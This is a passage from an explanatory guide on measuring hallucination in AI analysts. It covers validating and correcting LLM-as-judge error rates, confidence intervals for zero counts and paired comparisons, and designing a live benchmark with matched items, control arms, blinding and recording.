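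A language model can grade more free text than people can, but the evaluator has to check how well it judges. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether each response abstained. To validate its labels, they had four graduate students, one of them an author, label 120 responses. They then left out one student at a time and tested whether the judge agreed with the other three about as often as that student did. The test allows the judge a margin, here 0.15, because a model is cheaper than a person. The judge passed against all four students, and the estimated probability that its label was at least as good as a randomly chosen student's was 0.98.

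This is good evidence that the judge can replace one of these annotators. But the result doesn't separate missed hallucinations from false alarms, and an evaluator needs both rates to correct a measured hallucination rate. It also pools responses from different models, although some models' responses may be harder for the judge to grade. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also tested on parts of the benchmark, so it graded some of its own responses.

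Monperrus tested five model judges. Each received a biography and a list of the false statements he had found across all the biographies, and had to pick out the ones that appeared in that biography. Precision is the share of the judge's picks that were correct, and recall is the share of the false statements in the biographies that it picked.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
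| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The best F1, 0.93, measures how well a judge matches text against a list of known errors. Even with the list, the best judge missed one false statement in eight. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four errors when it wrote Monperrus's biography, so it would presumably have missed some errors without the list. An evaluator grading new answers from an AI analyst has no such list, and Monperrus points out that the method can't detect a new hallucination.

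### Correcting an observed rate

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. Here, sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The judge's flags include real hallucinations and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

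true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating disease rates from imperfect screening tests. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, it works out like this:

| | Comparison system | System with gate | Delta |
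|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
| Corrected rate | 5.9% | 1.2% | 4.7 points |

Correcting the hallucination rates for grading errors barely changes the difference between the two arms, but it raises the estimated share of hallucinations removed by the gate from 40% to 80%. The observed rates understate this share because about 5 percentage points of each are false alarms, or sound answers flagged as hallucinations. In the arm with the gate, false alarms make up more than four fifths of the flagged answers.

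The first formula also provides a quick check on a judge. Unless the judge is worse than chance, its false-alarm rate can't exceed the observed rate, apart from random variation. On PHANTOMBENCH's questions about dates, the judge flagged only 1.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses, so its false-alarm rate on those responses was at most about 1.4%. This doesn't show how many hallucinations the judge missed, or how often it raised false alarms on other models' responses. If the corrected rate is negative, either the true rate is close to zero or the specificity estimate is too low.

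The correction treats human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human errors carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and a person catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 2% of the sound answers, about 20 more. The judge described above would flag 18 of the real hallucinations and about one of the person's mistakes. The judge's sensitivity would then appear to be 19 out of 40, or 48%, and the corrected hallucination rate would be about 4%, the share of answers the person flagged, instead of the true 2%. If the evaluator knows how often the person errs, and the person and the judge err independently, a similar calculation can remove this error too.

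### A delta produced by the judge

The correction above assumes that the judge errs equally often on both systems. Suppose that neither system hallucinates at all, but the judge passes 91% of the comparison system's answers and 95% of the gated system's. The observed hallucination rates will be 9% and 5%, and the gate will appear to have prevented 4 hallucinations per 100 answers. Correcting both rates with the gated system's specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90 widens the gap, giving 4.7% and 0%, so the gate appears to have eliminated hallucination.

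A safeguard can easily cause such a difference. If it makes the model write shorter answers with citations, a judge that tends to flag long, uncited answers will raise fewer false alarms, as the low marks that Norman and colleagues' scorer gave the physician suggest.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which judge errors reversed a comparison between two models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the two model judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is also the denominator in the correction for judge error. This measure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The two judges scored 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

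| Estimate of Gemma's lead (true value +4.8 points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The 95% intervals for the first two rows exclude zero, so an evaluator would have confidently picked the wrong winner. Using separate error rates removes this false confidence, but the resulting intervals are too wide to be useful because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies every error in the estimates.

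Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's quality separately for each system and reporting the difference between them with an interval. A difference near zero doesn't prove that using the same error rates for both systems is safe. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the raw grades and the shared correction both indicated with statistical confidence that Gemma was less accurate.

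A form of prediction-powered inference did best in these tests. In its simplest version, the evaluator subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on a labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on everything else. For example, if the judge flags 10% of 2,000 answers, and flags 20 in a separate sample of 200 where people flag 12, the estimate is 10% minus 4 percentage points, or 6%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this estimate varies less than the one from the sensitivity-and-specificity correction.

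Their proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true rate in the labelled set differs from the rate in the answers under test, for example because the evaluator reuses labels from an older and worse system. The sensitivity-and-specificity correction still works in that case, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. A fresh random sample from each system avoids both problems, but the evaluator must then label two sets. On the biology questions, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

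### How many labels the correction needs

The precision of a corrected rate is limited by the labels used to correct it. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues found that the ordinary 95% interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate. Their own interval, which also accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, contained it about 95% of the time.

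That uncertainty is large when hallucination is rare. In the example with the gate, suppose the observed 6% comes from 1,000 answers, and the evaluator estimated the judge's error rates from 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the interval around the corrected rate of 1.2% runs from 0 to about 6%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, because nearly all the answers are sound and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling, the evaluator would label about 11 sound answers for each hallucinated one.

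It may be better to have people label a sample of answers and not use the judge. If they labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and found two hallucinations, the 95% interval would run from 0.3% to 3.6%, which is narrower than the corrected interval for the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and direct human labelling gave a more precise estimate than any of them. On an easier benchmark, a judge gave a more precise estimate than human labelling.

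In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, adjusting the pass mark for uncertainty about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which gives steadier estimates when labels are scarce but adds a small bias.

### What a zero count allows

Even a perfect judge sees only some of the questions that users might ask. The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n questions is

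p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the test finds no hallucinations, p is 0 and the interval has no width, as though the evaluator were certain that the system never hallucinates. Resampling the results doesn't help, since every sample from a set of zeros is all zeros. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large samples.) With zero hallucinations in n answers, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to

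3.84 / (n + 3.84)

In Chethan's factory experiment, all 72 answers were right in the arm with listed codes. The upper confidence limit on the rate of wrong results is about 5%, so the true rate could be that high, or higher if questions about the same factory tend to succeed or fail together. The rate of invented identifiers needs no confidence interval because the software guarantees that it is zero.

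Supporting a claim of a very low hallucination rate takes a much larger test. The upper limit of the Wilson interval falls to 1% only after about 380 answers without a hallucination, and to 0.1% after about 3,840, far more than the 100 interactions behind LinkedIn's figure. Monperrus found no false statements in biographies from 13 models and concluded that zero hallucination is achievable, but each model wrote only one biography, and the interval for 0 of 1 runs from 0 to 79%.

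### Comparing two systems item by item

When both systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them on each one. Suppose a test of 200 items gives these results:

| | Gated system hallucinates | Gated system doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline hallucinates | 60 | 24 |
| Baseline doesn't | 6 | 110 |

The baseline hallucinates on 84 items (42%) and the gated system on 66 (33%), so the delta is 9 points. Only the 24 items on which the baseline alone hallucinates and the 6 on which the gated system alone does contribute to it. The 95% interval for the delta is

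(24 − 6)/200 ± 1.96 × √(24 + 6 − (24 − 6)²/200) / 200

which is about 4 to 14 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the two rates as coming from different sets of questions, the interval would run from about 0 to 18 points and just include zero.

The exact McNemar test uses the same 30 items. If the gate made no difference, each item would be equally likely to favour either system. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction, would then be about 0.001. The 0.15% given for the 22-to-5 split in *Semantic Layers* comes from the same calculation.

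Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why pairing helps. Two systems usually find the same questions hard, so an unlucky selection of hard questions raises both rates, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference. If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's paper prints a reduction of a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

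A gate that can only block answers can't add a hallucination to a set of drafts, so the six items on which only the gated system hallucinates must result from new drafts, revised answers or mistakes by the judge. The evaluator can read them to find out which.

### Repeated runs and temperature 0

Language models' answers vary from run to run, so evaluators often ask each question several times. The repeated answers aren't independent evidence about how the system handles new questions. Suppose a system always hallucinates on 10 of 50 questions and never on the other 40. Running each question ten times produces 500 answers and a hallucination rate of 20%. Treating the answers as 500 separate items gives a margin of error of 3.5 points. The correct margin is 11 points, because the test contains only 50 questions.

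The same problem arises when several questions concern one document or table. Miller found that on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which uses several paraphrases of each question, cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

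An evaluator can allow for repeated runs by resampling whole items:

1. Draw items at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, include all its runs from both systems.
3. Calculate the delta.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the deltas.

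If several items depend on the same table, the evaluator should resample whole groups of items rather than single items. If the rates include a correction for judge errors, Fiedler also resamples the labelled answers each time, so that the interval reflects uncertainty in both the test items and the correction. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles paired comparisons and repeated runs. Resampling still gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few items, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for small tests with grouped questions.

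Repeated runs make an estimate more precise, up to a point. In Miller's example, the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running each question four times halves the variance of the measured rate, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Running four times as many questions once each takes the same number of runs as four repeats, but would reduce the variance by three quarters.

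Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't remove all the variation between runs, as Khatchadourian found with financial agents, and even a perfectly repeatable system's results would still depend on which questions it was asked. In Miller's example, a model that always gives its most probable answer turns a 60% chance of success into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. The uncertainty about the average is then as large as with a single run at the normal temperature, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

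Lowering the temperature can also change the hallucination rate. Suppose the chance of hallucinating on a yes-or-no question varies evenly across questions from 0 to two thirds, so the system hallucinates on 33% of questions in normal use. At temperature 0, it hallucinates only where the chance exceeds one half, which is 25% of questions. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting.

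## How to design a live benchmark

Most of the weaknesses in the experiments so far come from their design. For example, GROUND's comparison systems never received the access rules, and no later calculation can show how they would have performed with them. An evaluator has to make such design decisions before the main run, in roughly the order below. The running example is a company that wants to know whether a gate makes its AI analyst more reliable.

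### Fixing the claim and the rates

A testable claim specifies the questions, the comparison and the size of the effect, such as "On the finance team's questions, adding the gate prevents at least 10 wrong answers per 100 questions and loses no more than 5 right ones." "The gate reduces hallucination" is too vague to test. The primary rate is wrong answers as a share of all items. The limit on lost right answers is just as important, because a gate that blocks answers at random also lowers the primary rate.

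For a similar reason, Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, chose two primary measures before running the test. In the system tested, an optimiser picks credit cards for a customer, a language model explains the choice, and fixed rules remove any claim that doesn't match the optimiser's output. One measure is the share of claims that pass, and the other is the number of passing claims per explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was allowed to repair its failed claims, the share that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, which alone would have looked like an improvement, but the number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67.

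The evaluator should also write down which results would count against the gate. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* lists such results. One is that adding the gate to the instruction does not reduce hallucination in a larger test, which would mean the gate adds no value. Two of the paper's three models already showed no reduction in its 50-item test.

The plan should fix the number of items and runs, and the reasons for excluding an answer. Do Rosario and colleagues froze their set-up before the main run and ruled out repeating any part of it because of its result. Without such a rule, evaluators can keep rerunning any arm whose results they dislike.

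### Building matched items

The clearest way to test abstention is to ask the same question with and without the evidence that answers it, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. A third version, with a different value in the data, shows whether the model reads the evidence at all. For the question "How much did marketing spending rise in the first quarter?", the three versions might be:

1. The spending table shows a rise of 4%.
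2. The same table shows a rise of 40%.
3. The table has no rows for the first quarter.

Everything else stays the same. A model that answers from memory or from what is typical will fail the second version, and a model that guesses will fail the third. A hundred questions built this way give 200 answerable and 100 unanswerable items.

It is better to create unanswerable items by removing the evidence for answerable questions than by writing different questions. If the different questions were mostly about salaries, a gate that blocked every salary question would score well on them without checking any evidence. It is also better to delete only the rows needed to answer the question, because a missing table is too easy to spot.

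The evaluator then has to confirm that the third version is unanswerable. They can search the remaining data for other copies of the answer, such as a monthly report that repeats the quarterly total. They can run the model on the question with no data to see whether it can answer from its training alone, although this is unlikely for a company's private figures. Someone from the finance team should also try to answer the third version.

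That person should help write the questions too. Norman and colleagues say they learned "the hard way" that experts have to take part from the start. A political consultant helped write their questions about voting, but the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves and brought in a physician only to answer them.

Ambiguous and conflicting cases need their own sets, perhaps 50 of each, because neither a single figure nor a bare refusal is the best response. The evaluator can create a conflict by adding a second table with a different total. The evaluator should keep these results out of the primary rate, since they depend on which answers the evaluator accepts.

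### Piloting until the baseline makes enough errors

A benchmark can't show whether a gate works if the model rarely errs. Suppose the baseline gives five wrong answers in 300, and the gate removes all five without adding any. By the exact McNemar test, a 5-to-0 split in either direction has a 6% probability if the gate makes no difference, so even a perfect gate's result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. With six errors, the probability is 3%. Real gates miss some errors, and evaluators will also want to estimate the size of the effect, so several dozen baseline errors are a more sensible target.

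A baseline that always fails is also a problem, because almost any check would improve on it. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025), a system with only prompts hallucinated on 100% of its tasks, one with a single gate on 25%, and one with two gates on 0%. The 25% was two tasks, which implies that there were only eight. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that the second gate helps.

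*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* uses programming tasks of middling difficulty for the model under test, which makes differences easier to detect. However, selecting items by their results can exaggerate the effect of a safeguard such as a gate. Suppose the baseline has a 30% chance of error on every one of 300 questions, and the evaluator keeps the 90 or so that it got wrong in the pilot. If the baseline answers those again, it will get only about 30% of them wrong, even without a gate. An evaluator who compared the baseline's pilot answers with new gated ones would credit the gate with the whole drop from a 100% error rate. Every arm therefore has to answer the chosen items afresh.

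The pilot should also show whether the expected kind of error occurs. In *VReAct*, which they describe as a pilot, Afoud and Wu (2026) wanted to study silent errors, meaning wrong answers with no sign that anything has gone wrong. Their agents without checks ran on a small model and answered none of ten questions, because every run reached a limit on steps or tokens. With checks but no planning stage, the agent answered eight of ten. But the unchecked agents never got far enough to be confidently wrong, and Afoud and Wu report their original hypothesis as untested.

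A pilot can expose faults in the test software as well. Do Rosario and colleagues first ran their whole system on 107 questions that had caused trouble earlier, and found five defects. One was a classifier that was failing silently, which would have caused every abstention in the main run to count as a wrong answer.

### Choosing the arms

Each arm adds one thing to the arm before it:

| Arm | What the system has | Compare with | What the difference measures |
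|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live model, tools and evidence | | |
| 2 | Arm 1 plus an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient | Arm 1 | The instruction |
| 3 | Arm 2 plus the definitions and rules that the gate uses | Arm 2 | The added information |
| 4 | Arm 3 plus the full gate | Arm 3 | The gate's checks and feedback |
| Scripted | Prepared answers and the gate, with no model | The expected verdicts | Whether the software works as specified |

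Comparing arm 4 with arm 1 gives the effect of the whole package, which a company may want to know when deciding whether to install it.

Arm 3 matters because added text can greatly change a model's answers, but it is easy to leave out, as GROUND's evaluation did. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment* describes a test in which a model analysed charts from incomplete data. As the prompt gained more rules that took no account of the missing data, the hallucination rate rose from 20% to nearly 90%. With rules about staying within the evidence, it remained near 35%. Each figure seems to be based on only about 18 answers, but a rise that large is unlikely to be chance. If a gate comes with a long list of rules for the model, the list itself may improve or worsen the model's answers.

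All the live arms need the same model, tools, evidence and number of attempts. If the gate returns faulty drafts for revision, the model gets a second attempt in arm 4 but not in the other arms. The evaluator can correct this by giving every arm two attempts. In arms 1 to 3, the software asks the model to check its draft and submit a final answer. In arm 4, the request also lists any faults the gate found, and the gate then checks the final answer.

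Running both arms on the same software prevents accidental differences between them. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an agent that handles airline customers' requests. Its booking tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that the airline's policy forbids, so gates check commands before the tools run them. Both arms used the same code, with the gates attached in one and detached in the other. Afoud and Wu, by contrast, could not separate the effect of their checks from that of other rules, such as limits on repeated actions, because the agents differed in both their checks and these rules.

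Reddy and colleagues also looked at where the improvement occurred. With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of runs. The gain was 19.2 points on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something and 5.0 points, with an interval that included zero, on the other 24. A large gain on those 24 tasks would have suggested that something besides the gates differed between the arms.

Repeating the experiment with new random seeds produced nearly the same gain, 12.3 points instead of 12.4, so the original result was probably not a lucky run. But the repeat used the same 50 tasks, and even with three times as many runs, the 95% interval still ran from about 4 to 21 points. An evaluator who wants a narrower interval needs more tasks.

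Besides known good and bad answers, the scripted arm should include a case in which the gate itself crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the command through when they crash. This keeps a software fault from blocking legitimate requests, but it also makes a broken gate look like one that detected no problem.

### What to record

For each answer, the evaluator should keep:

- the exact model version and settings
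- the data snapshot and the date given to the system
- the full prompt as the model received it
- every draft and revision, the gate's verdict on each, and the rule behind the verdict
- the final answer shown to the user
- any invalid output, crash or run that hit a limit
- the number of model calls, the cost and the time taken

The prompt belongs on this list because the system may not receive the intended one. Do Rosario and colleagues found from the logs, only after their main run, that their own product had not received the instruction to decline. By contrast, their software checked the product's model version setting before every run and stopped if it had changed.

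If the drafts in arm 4 are no better than those in arm 3, any improvement must come from blocking or revision. The record of rules matters because a gate's parts can differ greatly in quality. One of Reddy and colleagues' four gates was right all 161 times it blocked a command, while another was right only 5% of the time. Almost all of the overall gain came from the first, so a developer could consider removing the second.

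Invalid outputs can make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose a baseline hallucinates on 40 of 200 questions. A developer adds a safeguard that prevents none of these errors but makes the software crash on 20 of the 40. If the evaluator drops the crashes, the hallucination rate falls from 20% to 11% (20 of 180). For this reason, *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment* reports the number of invalid outputs beside each hallucination rate. Keeping invalid outputs in the total as a separate category also helps. They aren't abstentions, since the system didn't decline to answer, but the user gets no answer in either case.

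If the software discards invalid outputs, nobody can correct the pass rate later. Gupta's plan defined the pass rate as a share of all generated claims, but the program skipped any claim whose format it couldn't read. The raw outputs no longer exist, so the number of skipped claims is unknown.

A live benchmark needs to measure delay over the whole run. In *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into fixed rules for an agent's tool calls, each check took about 3 microseconds. But live runs took 21.3 seconds with the checks and 20.1 seconds without them, possibly because the agent has to find another way forward after a refusal. A checker based on a language model achieved about the same task success but made 347 extra model calls over 250 runs. Someone choosing between the two methods would want these figures as much as the hallucination rates.

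### Keeping the judge independent and blind

A judge that uses the gate's rules will repeat its mistakes, and Gupta's results show that such rules can differ widely from human judgement. Three people checked 25 claims to see whether every name and number mentioned was in the evidence. On the 24 claims with a usable majority, they agreed with the gate half the time, about the rate expected by chance. The gate had rejected some correct figures because of their format, such as 2400.0 where the evidence had 2400.00. It had also passed a claim that listed no names or numbers for it to check, although the sentence itself contained an unsupported phrase. The sample deliberately included many rejected claims, so it can't show the gate's overall accuracy, but the disagreement rules out using the gate as its own judge.

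For the finance questions, the judge can compare each figure with a reference that a person calculated independently. People or a language model must judge the free-text claims, and they shouldn't know which arm an answer came from. Do Rosario and colleagues showed the judges anonymous labels instead of product names, shuffled the questions, and matched the labels to the products only after grading.

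Even with names removed, the judge can tell which arm it is grading if the gate replaces blocked answers with a standard sentence or adds a "verified" badge to the rest. The evaluator can strip out badges and sort abstentions from answers in a separate first step, so that the judge sees only answers. Grading answers one at a time is also safer than asking which of two is better. When Gupta showed GPT-4o pairs of explanations, the model chose the first one 83% of the time, and reversing the order changed its preference in 66% of pairs.

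The plan should also cover missing grades. One of Do Rosario and colleagues' three judges reached a daily limit, which left 815 of 11,080 gradings one vote short. They collected the missing votes the next day, following a rule they had set in advance. This changed twelve final grades, ten of them in favour of their own product. If they had not already set the rule, readers would have had good reason to distrust those changes.

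### A worked example

Suppose the company runs the 100 matched sets and gets these invented results for arms 3 and 4, with no invalid outputs:

| | Arm 3: no gate | Arm 4: with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable items: right | 150 | 146 |
| Answerable items: wrong | 40 | 14 |
| Answerable items: abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Unanswerable items: answered | 50 | 15 |
| Unanswerable items: abstained | 50 | 85 |
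| Wrong answers, of all 300 items | 90 (30%) | 29 (10%) |
| Wrong answers, of answers given | 90 of 240 (38%) | 29 of 175 (17%) |
| False abstention rate | 5% | 20% |

The gate prevents 61 wrong answers, about 20 per 100 questions, and loses 4 right ones, about 1 per 100. Both figures meet the claim set in advance. False abstention rises from 5% to 20% because the system abstains on 30 more answerable questions. If the gate only blocks answers, 26 of those 30 had wrong answers before, so users lost little of value, although they would still have preferred correct answers.

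Part of the improvement comes from answering less, since the system with the gate gives 65 fewer answers. To measure that part, the evaluator can withhold 65 of arm 3's 240 answers at random. On average, this leaves 175/240 of the wrong answers, or about 66, and about 109 right ones. Random withholding would therefore have avoided about 24 of the 61 errors that the gate avoided. The gate avoided the other 37 by better selecting which answers to withhold, and it also kept 37 more right answers than random withholding would have.

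This control needs no new model runs, and the evaluator can repeat it thousands of times to see how much the result varies. About 95% of random draws would leave between 59 and 72 wrong answers. The gate left 29, which is far below that range. A stricter control withholds the 65 answers in which the model has the least confidence. If that works as well as the gate, the company may not need the gate.

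If the gate can also send answers back for revision, the totals may hide larger changes. A drop from 150 right answers to 146 could mean that the gate lost 4 right answers, or that it lost 12 and revisions corrected 8 wrong ones. You can tell which happened by comparing the saved drafts with the final answers.

The 95% interval for the reduction is about 16 to 25 points if the 300 items are independent. Results on the three versions of each question may be correlated, so the evaluator should resample the three versions together to get a more reliable interval.

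The result also depends on a third of the items being unanswerable. If only 5% of the finance team's real questions are unanswerable, and the error rates on each kind stay the same, the gate would cut wrong answers from about 21.5% to 7.4% of questions, preventing about 14 per 100 questions instead of 20. That still meets the target, and it would be the more accurate figure to give the finance team.

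### Reading the result

With arm 3 as in the example, these are the main possibilities:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Arm 4 gives far fewer wrong answers than random withholding would leave, and keeps nearly all the right ones | The gate works on these questions |
| Arm 4 withholds 65 answers and leaves about 66 wrong and 109 right | The gate merely abstains more |
| Arm 4 gives about 90 wrong answers, and the interval rules out a useful reduction | The gate doesn't help on these questions |
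| The interval includes both no effect and the 10-point target | Uninformative: the test needs more items |
| Many of the avoided errors reappear as invalid outputs | Uninformative about the gate until the developer fixes the software |

The test would also be uninformative if arm 3 had made few errors. The company should then write harder questions or accept that the gate has few errors to prevent. If arm 2 or arm 3 had already removed most of arm 1's errors, that improvement would be due to the instruction or the definitions, and a gate that added little might not be worth using.

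A large reduction is informative only if the benchmark could have produced a different result. That requires a live model that writes the answers, a comparison arm with the same information, and a judge that doesn't use the gate's rules. If any of these is missing, the first row of the table doesn't apply, however large the reduction.

Three repeats of the four live arms would take 3,600 answers. Do Rosario and colleagues collected about 12,000 answers and 33,000 judges' votes for under $900. An analyst that makes a dozen tool calls per question will cost more per answer, but the experts' time will probably be the larger expense for most companies.

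### Live or frozen data

A live test has to query a live model, but it can use a frozen copy of the company's data. If the test used the working database, a late invoice could change the correct revenue figure between one arm and the next. The evaluator would have to recalculate every reference answer for each run, and nobody could repeat the test later. A frozen copy also lets the evaluator create matched items by, for example, deleting a quarter's spending, which can't be done in the company's real accounts.

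A frozen copy of a database can answer queries nobody expected, unlike a set of recorded tool responses. The evaluator must also freeze the date, or "last quarter" will soon fall outside the data, as it did in *Semantic Layers*.

Frozen data leaves out some of the problems that cause an analyst to fail in live use. Tables arrive late, tools time out and someone renames a column. The questions may also come to differ from those in the benchmark. The evaluator can build a few of these problems into the snapshot, for example by including a table that stopped updating a week ago, but others will appear only in live use.

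The main comparison should therefore use frozen data, followed by a smaller check on real traffic, as Song recommends. The company could randomly assign users to the version with or without the gate and have finance staff label a random sample of responses. If the rates on real traffic were 21.5% and 7.4%, 100 labelled responses from each version would detect the difference about four times in five. Live data suits a product whose users mainly need the latest figures, such as the cryptocurrency assistant, but both versions should then receive each question at the same moment.

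### Public or private items

Norman and colleagues argue for publishing a benchmark's questions, code and scores so that other researchers can find mistakes and repeat the test, and many teams can share the experts' work. They think expertise is worth its cost because good questions stay useful long after a model is obsolete. They doubt that companies will produce such benchmarks, since a company has little reason to pay for something its competitors can use.

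They don't answer the most practical objection, that published answers can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also adjust a gate until it passes the published items.

Keeping the items secret doesn't fully prevent this kind of tuning. Norman and colleagues describe an image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. With that many attempts, a team can find a model that happens to suit the hidden test. Norman and colleagues conclude that developers need tests they can run repeatedly on their own, so that they don't use the public scoring set for development.

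With matched sets, the evaluator can publish the questions, code and grading rules, but draw new values and change which rows are missing for every release. A model that repeats a memorised "4%" would then be wrong whether the new table shows 7% or no figure. Developers could still write rules to suit the published wording, so the evaluator should keep some question sets private and limit how often anyone can run them.

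A company testing its own AI analyst usually can't publish its financial data. It can still publish the design, the counts for each arm and a version of the test with invented accounts. Outsiders could run that version, but they would have to trust the company's report of the results on its real data.
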